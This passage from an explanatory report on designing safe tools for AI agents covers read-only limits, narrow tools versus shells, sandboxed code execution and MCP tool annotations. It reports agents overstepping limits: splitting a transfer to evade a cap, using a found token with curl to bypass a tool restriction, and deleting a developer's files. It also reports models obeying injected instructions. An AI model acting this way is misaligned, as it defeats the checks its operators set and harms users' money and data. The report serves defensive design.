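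The "safe outputs" system is less safe than its name implies. It still posts a foolish comment if the comment meets every limit. The permitted operations can include merging a pull request, and GitHub warns that some configurations do this automatically. The system also has no rollback, so if the third of three writes fails, the first two stay in place.

The agent also doesn't learn whether its writes worked. It receives an identifier confirming only that the server recorded the request. It can mark a request to run only if another succeeds, but it can't read an error message and try something else. Safe outputs therefore suit jobs that end in a few predictable writes, such as a nightly report, but would be awkward for a task in which each change depends on the result of the last.

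### Where to enforce the limit

A service can enforce a read-only limit in its tool list, in the agent's credential, in the database or in a filter that inspects each query. Supabase's MCP server combines two of these. Its execute_sql tool lets agents run any query written in SQL, the standard database language. The tool list alone can't make this tool read-only, because it can both read and write.

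When a deployer adds read_only=true to the server's address, Supabase runs these queries as a read-only user of Postgres, its underlying database system. Postgres then rejects any change that this user lacks permission to make. The setting also disables the server's other tools that change things, such as those that pause a project or delete a branch (a separate copy of the database for development). Supabase recommends using the setting by default, but the deployer has to add it.

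The second part of that protection came later, in a change that diksipav (2025) proposed. Until then, read-only mode covered only the two tools that run SQL. An agent in read-only mode could apparently still have paused the whole project, because pausing isn't a database query and so isn't limited by the database user's permissions. A Supabase reviewer asked for tests showing that each newly disabled tool returned an error. That was sensible, because somebody has to remember to classify every tool the company adds.

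Unlike a tool list, a limit in the credential also covers calls that bypass the MCP server, such as the curl command at PocketOS. It works only if the service issues credentials that distinguish reading from writing, and GitHub's older "classic" tokens often don't. GitHub's MCP server hides tools that a classic token can't use (GitHub, 2026), but issue_read and issue_write need the same broad repo permission, so a token that allows one also allows the other. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant read access alone. The server still shows the model every tool, but GitHub's API rejects calls that the token doesn't permit. Turning on read-only mode as well prevents these failed calls.

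The filter is the weakest of the four. *Query*, an unofficial Supabase server that its developer stopped maintaining after the official one appeared, assessed the risk of each SQL query from its text. A filter like this has to predict what a query will do, but the effect also depends on functions and automatic rules stored in the database, which the text doesn't show. The filter must also interpret SQL exactly as the database does, through every new version. Database permissions avoid the need for prediction because the database checks them at the moment of the change. Filters are still useful for giving the agent an early, readable explanation of why a query won't run.

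### Hard cases

Suppose a database function rewrites a table of sales totals before returning the month's total. A query that calls this function begins with SELECT, SQL's word for reading, so an agent could easily run it believing that nothing would change. If the agent connects as a read-only user, the database normally refuses the write and the query fails. But Postgres lets a function's owner set it to run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and then the write can succeed. Whoever sets up the read-only user should therefore check which functions it can call.

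Reads that cost money are harder to classify. Fielding treats following an advertising link as safe, although it often charges the advertiser's account. *Safe interactions*, from the web standards body W3C, calls it wrong to publish a link that charges your credit card when you follow it. The two positions are consistent if a request is unsafe only when it commits the person making it to an obligation. By that test, a tool that buys a credit report counts as a write. A data service that charges a few cents per search is closer to a read, but an unattended agent could run thousands of searches, so the provider should also cap the spending.

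An export tool that returns rows of data in its response is reading. If it saves the rows to a file behind a public link, it has created something that other people can open, so read-only mode should remove the tool.

Even a strictly read-only tool can bring in injected instructions, for instance from a public issue. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of search_emails, a tool whose danger depends on what else is in the session, such as a tool that can send data outside. Making one service read-only stops an agent from changing its data but doesn't keep that data secret.

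Providers can limit what read tools return. GitHub's server removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. An optional lockdown mode also withholds content in public repositories unless its author has permission to change the code. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public needs that content, and GitHub lists such sorting among the cases for leaving lockdown off, provided the workflow has other controls. According to the copy on Claude Marketplaces, Supabase's description of execute_sql warns the model not to follow instructions that appear in query results, which helps only if the model follows the warning.

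A tool that appears only to read can also write if one of its arguments selects the method. Websites had this problem long ago, when content-editing software used addresses such as "page?do=delete", and a crawler that fetched every link could delete pages. Fielding makes the site's owner responsible for disabling such an action when a request uses a safe method. For an agent tool, the equivalent is to classify the tool by the most consequential method it accepts, or to have the server check the method on every call.

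The execute_sql tool takes SQL as its argument, and that SQL determines whether the call reads data or changes it. Google Cloud handles this by offering a second tool, execute_sql_readonly, for its Cloud SQL databases. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, this second tool runs with the permissions of the logged-in database user. A deployer can therefore have the database enforce the limit as well by logging the agent in as a user with read-only permissions.

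## Narrow typed actions compared with shells and code execution

A database tool such as execute_sql takes a small program as its argument, so it can do almost anything the database permits. A shell such as bash can do even more, because it can start any other program on the machine. Narrow tools, which do one job and accept only a few checked arguments, rule out more mistakes. But agents often get more done with code, so someone has to decide how much freedom each task justifies.

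### Reachable effects

A tool's reachable effects are all the changes that a single valid call to it could make with a given credential. A statement such as "refunds go only to the card that paid" stays true after any single call if none of those changes would make it false. The smaller the set of reachable effects, the more such statements stay true, whatever the model decides. An agent with several tools can reach the effects of all of them, and the designer also has to consider what repeated calls could add up to.

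A tool with a typed schema can still allow a large set of actions. Cloudflare, a web hosting and security company, offers an MCP server with a tool named execute. According to Carey's *Code Mode*, this tool takes one argument, a string of JavaScript code. The schema requires the argument to be text, but the code can call any operation in Cloudflare's API that the user's permissions allow.

A deployer can usually tell from a narrow tool's schema and documentation what effects it can have. Few people could list all the possible effects of a shell, even on their own laptop, because these include changes to any file that the agent's user account can modify and any operation that a remote service will accept from a credential stored on the machine.

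### One refund through three interfaces

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer paid $80 for order 4417, one mug arrived broken, and the agent should refund $18.

The shop could give the agent a narrow tool, refund_order, which takes an order ID, an amount in dollars and a reason code. The code must be damaged, missing, late or duplicate, and the shop's server accepts "duplicate" only if it finds two matching payments. The server sends the money back to the card that paid, so the agent can't name another destination. It also caps the total refund on any order at $200. If the customer paid *p* and has already received *r*, the server accepts an amount *a* only when

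0 < *a* ≤ min(*p*, 200) − *r*.

The refund limit for order 4417 is $80 before the $18 refund and $62 after it. If the agent enters 1800 instead of 18 because it treats the amount as cents, the server rejects the request.

Alternatively, the shop could let the agent call its payment company's general API, which can refund any payment, charge a saved card or transfer money to a bank account. If the payment company, like most, rejects refunds larger than the original payment, an $1,800 refund on order 4417 would fail here too, but the same refund on a $2,500 order would go through.

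Or the shop could give the agent a shell on a machine that stores the API key. The agent can then do everything the API allows, and it can also write a script that works through every order in the shop. This table shows which mistakes the agent could make with a single call:

| Mistake | Refund tool | Payments API | Shell with the API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund more than the customer paid | No | No | No |
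| Refund $1,800 instead of $18 on a $2,500 order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send money to the wrong bank account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Charge the customer instead of refunding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refund thousands of orders | No | No | Yes |
| Delete the shop's files or publish the key | No | No | Yes |
| Refund the wrong customer's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give "damaged" as the reason when the parcel was late | Yes | Yes | Yes |

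Even with a shell, the agent can't refund more than the customer paid, because the payment company checks this on its own server. With the refund tool, the agent can still refund the wrong customer, but never more than $200 per order. The shop could narrow the tool further by tying each session to the customer who opened the chat, so that the tool accepts only that customer's orders.

Narrow tools also make supervision easier. A manager can approve "refund $18 on order 4417, damaged" at a glance, but would have to read a script line by line to see that it does the same thing. Logs of past calls are easy to read for the same reason.

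The drawback of narrow tools is that somebody has to build and maintain each one, and none will cover every request. If the shop owes a customer $350, refund_order fails and a person has to step in. The shop probably wants that for refunds, but it would be tiresome for every unusual request.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the tool

The refund tool caps the total per order because an agent could easily get around a cap on each call, for example by paying out $1,000 in five refunds of $200. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) describes an experiment in which a model did much the same.

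The experiment used a simulated bank to test two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a transfer to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests under three conditions: with no tools, with a transfer tool that recorded violations but let them through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. There were 50 requests in each of five categories, which made 1,500 runs across the two models and three conditions.

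In one example, the request was to send $2,000 as an "internal" correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. The rates at which the models attempted or completed forbidden transfers varied widely:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
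| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. According to the abstract, neither did Mistral, but the results section lists violation rates of 2% for claims of authority, 18% for arithmetic and 18% for emergencies. Mistral's rate for emergencies was also 18% with tools.

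Yu and colleagues conclude that tool access drives unsafe behaviour. The evidence is limited, since they tested two fairly weak models on one task with requests designed to cause trouble. They also compared models with a tool to models without one, so the experiment doesn't measure whether narrow tools are safer than broad ones. It does show that a limit written in the prompt can fail often, even when the model can state the limit correctly. A service that checks each transfer separately would also have accepted the $2,000 sent in two halves.

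On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the tool blocked them, but completed them only 41% of the time when it didn't. The paper attributes the difference to enforcement, which is puzzling because the 41% comes from the condition without enforcement. Its broader advice to count attempts as well as completed violations is still sensible, because a provider that logs refused calls can find out which limits agents repeatedly hit.

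### Narrow tools in coding agents

Most coding agents have a shell because their work is so varied, but their builders have also found narrow tools useful for editing files. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence in *SWE-agent*. They designed a set of commands for models and tested it mainly with GPT-4 Turbo.

In a plain shell, an agent usually changes a file by rewriting all of it or by using sed, a search-and-replace command. Neither method shows the agent the edited file. SWE-agent's edit command takes a start line, an end line and the replacement text, and then displays the result. It also runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors. If an edit would introduce a serious error, such as a missing parenthesis, the command discards the edit and returns an error message that describes the problem, with a prompt to try again.

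Yang and colleagues tested this design with parts removed. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, the agent solved 18.0% with the full edit command, 15.0% without the linter and 10.3% with no edit command. A separate agent that had only a shell solved 11.0%. The linter probably helped because editing errors tended to compound. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit.

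Special tools did not always help. One search command showed results one at a time, and agents paged through every match until they ran out of budget or context window. Agents solved 12.0% of tasks with this command and 15.7% with no search commands.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, the project had also produced mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, *Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). Better models seem to need less help with editing. The experiment counted solved tasks, not damage, so it supports narrow tools as a way to reduce errors but provides little evidence of how bad the remaining errors are.

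*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent that developers at the Brazilian software company Zup use daily. Its edit tool takes a file name, the old text and the new text, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the parts of the file that should stay the same. The team chose this form because models tended to cut off or omit material when they rewrote long files.

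CodeGen also tells the model to read a file before editing it, so that it doesn't try to change code that no longer exists or never did. This rule is only in the prompt, but the edit tool could enforce it by rejecting edits to files the model hasn't read.

The shell was both the most useful and the most dangerous tool. Zup can block it completely, block particular commands through a configuration file, or require a person to approve each use, and it logs every command. Developers tend to switch to autonomous mode as they grow more confident, which removes the approval step. Like any list of exclusions, the list of blocked commands doesn't stop harmful commands that nobody thought to include.

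Pinto and colleagues report that better tool design improved CodeGen's reliability more than changes to the prompt did. They publish no measurements, so this is the team's judgment from experience.

### The case for code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, a system in which the model acts by writing Python instead of filling in the arguments of separate tools. CodeAct raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points over the alternatives and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

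Two companies applied the idea to MCP tools in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, argues that models have read code from millions of real projects but have seen few tool calls, most of them artificial ones made for training. It reports that agents could handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when the tools were presented as functions in TypeScript (JavaScript with types), but it gives no figures.

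Their other argument is that ordinary tool calls waste work. If an agent wants the total of last month's 400 refunds, all 400 records pass through the model, which then has to add them up. A program can fetch the records, add the amounts and return one number. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* makes the same point, and adds that loading every tool's definition at the start slows agents down and raises costs. Carey calculates that separate tools for Cloudflare's 2,500 or more endpoints would use 1.17 million tokens, while its two code-based tools use about 1,000.

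Some developers prefer to skip special tools altogether. In a note on Anthropic's article, Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs did the job better. *Designing APIs for Agents* (2026), an opinion piece from Freestyle, a company that rents out virtual machines, recommends a general exec function that runs any command. Freestyle came to this view after agents constantly misused the special functions it once offered for tasks such as installing packages. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, and its exec function runs commands on a rented machine, where a mistake usually does much less harm than in a shop's payment account.

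The most useful measurements come from Mak and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft. They compared several interfaces on two tests of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with 174 tasks, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. The table gives the average score and the estimated cost per task for three of the interfaces:

| Test and model | Typed tools | Code limited to typed tools | Bash alone |
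|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9%, $1.20 | 52.9%, $0.64 | 69.4%, $0.37 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 67.1%, $0.56 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 48.5%, $0.48 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8%, $0.52 | 37.8%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |

Bash beat typed tools every time and used 19–72% fewer tokens. Giving the agent typed tools as well as bash brought no detectable improvement.

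This is strong evidence that bash gets more work done, though the particular typed tools tested may explain part of the gap. TheAgentCompany came without typed tools for models, so the researchers wrote 60, and agents might have scored higher with a better set. The scores also measure completed work, so they don't show how often an agent with bash deleted or changed something it shouldn't have. Mak and colleagues recommend bash where the deployer can isolate the code that the agent runs, and code limited to typed tools where security rules require a fixed list of actions.

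### Code that can call only typed functions

Letting an agent write code that can call only typed tools is a compromise between narrow tools and a shell. In the version that Varda and Pai describe, the agent's software fetches the schema of each connected MCP server and turns every tool into a TypeScript function. The model receives the function definitions and a single tool that runs code.

When the model submits a program, the software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The standard functions for opening network connections return errors. The program can affect the outside world only by calling the typed functions. Each call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which holds the access tokens, adds the right one and forwards the request to the MCP server. The program then prints whatever the model needs to read.

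If the shop used this design, the agent could write a program that looked up 20 complaints and called refund_order for each. The program couldn't charge a card, because no function does that, and it couldn't print the API key, because the key never enters the sandbox. Varda and Pai write that the AI can't write code that leaks keys. This is true of keys the supervisor holds, but a program could still leak a password that a function returned as data.

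If the program misreads a column of order numbers, it could refund the wrong 500 customers in a few seconds, even if every call stays within the $200 limit. The shop therefore also needs an hourly cap on refunds. Every call passes through the supervisor, so it can enforce that cap or pause for approval.

This protection depends on how narrow the functions are. Cloudflare's own server also runs code in a sandbox without exposing the token, but it offers a general function that can send any request to Cloudflare's API. Carey explains that the user chooses which permissions to grant when connecting the agent, and those permissions limit what the code can do. If the user grants all of them, the sandbox still hides the token, but it doesn't prevent the code from making harmful changes to the account.

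Results for this design are mixed. In the tests by Mak and colleagues, it used 15–57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools but improved the score in only one of four comparisons. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of its calls succeeded, compared with 93.3% of direct calls, perhaps because one error can stop a whole program. Patel, Sen and colleagues found better results in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), where code matched or beat direct calls for 11 of 14 models on a standard function-calling test. In *E-Bench* (2026), letting models run code sharply reduced the number of tool calls on the tasks that needed the most of them, and often improved accuracy.

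*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) offers one explanation for such differences. In its tests, declaring the format of the data each function returned changed success rates by up to 40 percentage points for some agents and not at all for others. A model has to write code that reads fields from a result before it has seen one, so it may get the field names wrong. Tool providers can prevent this by describing outputs as carefully as inputs. In the example Varda and Pai published, the generated definitions allowed any output.

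Running code also gives attackers new openings. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, confirmed the savings in tokens and time but identified 16 classes of attack. For example, a malicious server can return an error message that contains instructions. The model reads the message to fix its program and may write the attacker's instructions into the next version. Felendler and colleagues recommend isolating the code, checking it before it runs and checking the results afterwards. A small set of typed functions also helps, because it limits what the attacker's code can do.

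The design is already common enough that some deployers will get it without asking for it. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) announced that the company's portals, which combine several MCP servers behind one address, would use code by default.

### Narrow tools beside a shell

Suppose the shop gives its agent both refund_order and a shell, and a configuration file on the same machine contains the payment key. The agent tries to refund $350, and refund_order rejects the call because it exceeds the $200 cap. To finish the task, the agent searches the disk, finds the key and uses curl to send the refund request to the payment company. The agent can do anything the shell allows, so the cap limits its refunds only when it uses refund_order.

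This is how the PocketOS agent used the token it found. Zup's developers ran into the same problem without a token when they blocked direct file deletion, because their agent could still delete files through the shell. Pinto and colleagues concluded that a restriction has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect.

The most reliable remedy is to keep the key off the agent's machine. The shop's server can hold the key and carry out refunds, so the agent never needs it. If the agent needs a key, the payment company could issue one that permits only small refunds. The shop can also restrict which addresses the shell may contact, though this is harder to maintain because ordinary work often needs the internet.

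Narrow tools are still worth having alongside a shell, because an agent will often take the easiest route. SWE-agent's edit command improved results even though the agent could also edit files with ordinary shell commands. Adding a narrow tool this way makes mistakes less frequent, but the agent can still make any of them through the shell.

### When no service stands between the agent and the files

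A company can protect a payment account or a hosted database with server-side checks. But a coding agent running on a developer's own computer can change files directly, without going through a server that could block the change. Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files this way in September 2026.

The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) notes in the Russian news report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The account is still detailed enough to be useful.

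The developer was working on software that analyses historical stock-option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent's instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It finished ten tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. Antipov reports that the script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, including 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 of the developer's working files.

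The script also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine.

The agent had permission to delete the mirror and apparently meant to delete nothing else, so its mistake was a wrong belief about what its script would delete. A list of forbidden commands might not have helped, because the deletions happened inside a script the agent had written. A person asked to approve the script would have had to know about the junctions and notice that the code followed them to catch the mistake.

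A narrow tool for rebuilding the mirror could have checked each file's real location and blocked deletions outside the mirror's folder. But an agent with a shell could still have written its own script, especially if the tool had failed, as the existing script did. Operating system permissions can set a firmer limit. If the agent's account could read the live project but write only to the mirror, Windows would have blocked the other deletions, because permissions apply to a file no matter which link leads to it.

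Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Without WSL2, developers need to run the agent under a separate account or in a virtual machine. The virtual machine should contain a full copy of the project, with no links or shared folders that lead back to the original.

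## Marking irreversible actions in tool schemas

A provider that can't rule out harmful calls to a tool can still label the tool, so that the host can take more care before forwarding a call. The Model Context Protocol has had such labels, called annotations, since March 2025. They belong to the weakest grade of safeguard and help only if providers fill them in accurately and hosts act on them.

### The four hints

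Apart from a display title, the protocol defines four annotations, each either true or false. Their definitions and defaults appear in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a copy of the July 2026 schema. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, match each one to a decision that a host could base on it:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do when it is true |
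|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool may do more than add things | true | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

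The hints about destruction and repetition apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

Hosts have other uses for readOnlyHint. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel but others one at a time, to avoid conflicting changes. ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE".

### Following one call

The documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, includes an example tool that deletes a user's account. In the form a host receives, its schema would look roughly like this:

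```json
{
  "name": "delete-user",
  "description": "Delete a user account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "userId": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["userId"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a duplicate account, and the model requests delete-user with the ID 482. Since readOnlyHint is false, the host has no reason to skip confirmation. Since destructiveHint is true, the host displays a warning with the tool's name and the ID, and forwards the call only after the user approves. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the host can send the call again, because idempotentHint indicates that a second deletion would have no further effect. The first deletion may still have been a mistake, even though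 the call is safe to repeat.

Few hosts work this way. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents. In 39 of them, destructiveHint made no difference. Seven of these asked the user to approve ordinary calls anyway, and the other 32 had no approval step by default. Another host used a language model to judge each call. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI based its decision on the hints, prompting the user unless a tool's annotations describe it as read-only and non-destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world.

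Yao and colleagues also ran a test server whose delete tool carried the destructive label but had no other protection. Five of the seven hosts they tried deleted a note without asking. In a further test, the text the agent read included a planted instruction to delete a second note, about tax records. Models attempted that deletion 180 times and succeeded every time.

### Why a missing label counts as a warning

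If a server omits all four hints, the host should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. This is the kind of fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If a developer forgets to label a delete tool, the user still gets a confirmation prompt before the tool deletes anything.

The default works well if missing labels are rare. If they are common, a host that follows the rule will show the same warning for an unlabelled weather lookup as for an unlabelled command to drop a database. Users learn nothing from these warnings and soon stop reading them.

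Many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and could start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate for the whole server at once, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none and no server had them on only some tools. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so surveys of well-known servers understate how often annotations are missing.

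Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed remote servers and collected 98,291 tool definitions in July 2026. At least one hint was set on 74.0% of the tools, but 45.0% of the tools came from a single publisher that set all four hints on everything. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no hints. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful destructiveHint, partly because many of the tools that set it were read-only, where the hint doesn't apply. Only 3.1% were marked as destructive.

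Yao and colleagues estimated what would happen if every host obeyed the default and prompted for every tool not labelled as safe. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs would currently run the tool with no enforced approval. If hosts obeyed the default, this would fall to 5.4%, but users would also have to answer many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that looked dangerous but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

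This helps explain why so few hosts act on annotations. Dumbris describes a vicious circle in which server developers don't add annotations because most hosts ignore them, and host developers don't build features on annotations because most servers lack them.

### Destructive and irreversible are different things

The word "destructive" in the protocol describes what happens to existing data. A person who has to clean up after an agent cares more about whether anyone can reverse the action, which is a separate question:

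| | The user can undo it | The user can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Removes or overwrites something** | Moving a file to a trash folder | Erasing a file that has no backup |
| **Only adds something** | Creating a draft | Sending an e-mail |

Accurate labels can therefore lead a host to warn about the wrong actions. Moving a file to the trash removes it from its folder, so the tool that does this should have destructiveHint set to true. An e-mail tool only adds a message to somebody's inbox, so its destructiveHint can reasonably be false. A host that warned only about destructive tools would warn the user before moving a file to the trash but not before sending an e-mail.

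The openWorldHint field covers part of this gap. Codex CLI would still prompt before using an e-mail tool, because the tool interacts with the outside world. But "outside" can mean outside the company's network, as Hungerford and colleagues point out. A tool that posts announcements to all 5,000 employees on an internal system could then count as both non-destructive and closed-world, and Codex CLI would let the agent use it without prompting.

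No field in the protocol records whether an action is reversible or how long the user has to reverse it. If Railway had offered its volume deletion as an annotated tool, destructiveHint would have been true both when deletion was instant and after Railway added the 48-hour delay. A host could not have detected the change that mattered most to PocketOS. The protocol also has no field for the size of an effect, so a tool that deletes one draft has the same label as a tool that deletes a whole database.

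In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a workflow fails without any destructive action. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable. Preventing or repairing such failures requires information such as whether a booking went through, whether the software can hold it provisionally, and how to reverse it. Trofimov and Novikov list eight needs of this kind and conclude that the annotations don't fully meet any of them. The closest is idempotentHint, which indicates that repeating a call is safe but doesn't provide a way to identify the repeat.

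Even a field for reversibility would need a careful definition. In another of their examples, a company sends an offer to a supplier and then withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on it. The withdrawal restores the company's records but doesn't undo the supplier's costs. A provider that labels an action "reversible" could reasonably promise only that it can restore its own data.

### One tool, many possible effects

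An annotation applies to a whole tool, so it is the same for every call. A `delete_file` tool, for example, might move a file to the trash or erase it for good, depending on an argument called `permanent`. The annotation has to describe the worst case, so a host that relies on it will treat even moving a file to the trash as dangerous.

In the Specification Enhancement Proposal *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes letting servers adjust a tool's definition to the arguments of each call. The proposal's example is a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. It has to declare itself destructive, which leads to needless prompts and may make models avoid it. Under the proposal, the host would first send the intended arguments to the server through a new method, `tools/resolve`. If the call only reads, the server would return a version of the tool definition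 with `readOnlyHint` set to true. The host would then decide whether to prompt.

The same mechanism could report that a particular flight is refundable, if the protocol had a field for it. But the mechanism adds a round trip before each call, and the host still has to trust the server's answer. Reviewers also found unresolved problems, including that the returned definition could contain a different input schema, which might invalidate the arguments the host had just sent.

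A provider can get much of the benefit today by splitting the tool in two, with trash_file for recoverable deletions and erase_file for permanent ones. Each tool then has one kind of effect, which its name and description can state accurately. A deployer can also withhold erase_file from the agent. Splitting works less well when reversibility depends on the data, as with refundable and non-refundable fares, because the agent may not know which kind of fare it has.

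### Developers label the same action differently

The schema contrasts destructive updates with "only additive" ones, so a tool that replaces a customer's old address with a new one is destructive. The Nuxt guidance nevertheless marks an update tool as non-destructive. *Module fastmcp_extensions.annotations*, from Airbyte, which makes tools for moving data, classifies any tool that "updates or deletes existing data" as destructive. Developers following Nuxt's and Airbyte's guidance would therefore give the same address tool opposite labels.

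Other guides include reversibility in the definition of a destructive tool. Arcade's *Tool Annotations* defines one as a tool that may delete data or alter it irreversibly. A tool that overwrites a document while keeping every earlier version would be destructive under the protocol's definition but probably not under Arcade's.

Good examples were slow to appear. Everything, the protocol's demonstration server, annotated only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

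This confusion makes accuracy hard to measure. The 5.4% of pairs that Yao and colleagues estimate would still run unapproved involve destructive tools labeled as read-only or non-destructive. Including tools that the automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. But the study counted sending messages and moving money as destructive, so some of those labels may be correct by the protocol's definition, even though the user would have wanted a warning.

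The researchers also had trouble drawing this boundary. Language models had classified the tools, and two people rechecked 60 of them. In all five clear disagreements about destructiveness, the models had called something destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Renaming replaces the old name, so a strict reader of the schema might agree with the models' classification.

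### What a host can conclude from an untrusted hint

A server's developer writes its annotations, and nobody has to check them. When Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it. But he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag" when hosts can't trust it.

The answer depends partly on whether the hint marks a call as safe or harmful. Suppose a host asks the user whenever *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the call does unwanted harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user. A hint can change this decision only by changing *p*.

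The argument against skipping a check goes as follows:

1. Claiming that a tool is read-only costs a malicious server nothing.
2. Malicious servers will therefore make the claim at least as readily as honest ones.
3. So the claim doesn't help the host tell them apart, and it gives no reason to lower *p*.
4. If the host would have asked the user without the hint, it should still ask.

The second premise fails if the host has another reason to trust the server, for example because the deployer's own company runs it. Even then, the developer may have set the flag carelessly, so the host needs reason to trust the developer's competence as well as their honesty.

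A hint that a tool is destructive is more believable, because a malicious server usually has little to gain by making its own tool look dangerous. The hint gives the host some reason to raise *p* and add a check. A false hint usually does little harm beyond making the user answer an unnecessary question, though a server that labelled everything as destructive could train people to approve without reading.

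The cautious default removes much of this benefit. A host that follows it already prompts for unlabelled tools, so an explicit "destructive" label changes nothing unless the host responds more strongly to it, perhaps with a more detailed warning. The "read-only" and "non-destructive" labels do change its behaviour, but they are the ones that require trust.

Hosmer went further than Spahr-Summers, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The compromise was to call all the annotations hints, require hosts to treat them as untrusted by default, and let each host decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) keeps the requirement, except for trusted servers. According to the schema's comments, which are closer to Hosmer's position, clients should never base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's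 annotations. Read literally, this rule would forbid clients from adding a check because of an annotation as well as from skipping one, which is stricter than the argument supports.

In practice, most hosts make no such distinctions. Hungerford and colleagues report that these hosts treat installing a server as enough evidence that the user trusts it.

### Hints and contracts

Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which a system enforces. Their test is whether an annotation would still be useful if some servers set it incorrectly. If it would not, the guarantee belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool.

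Supabase's server illustrates the difference between a hint and a contract. A readOnlyHint on its SQL tool would mislead the host if the value were wrong. The read-only database user is a contract because Postgres rejects its writes regardless of the hint's value.

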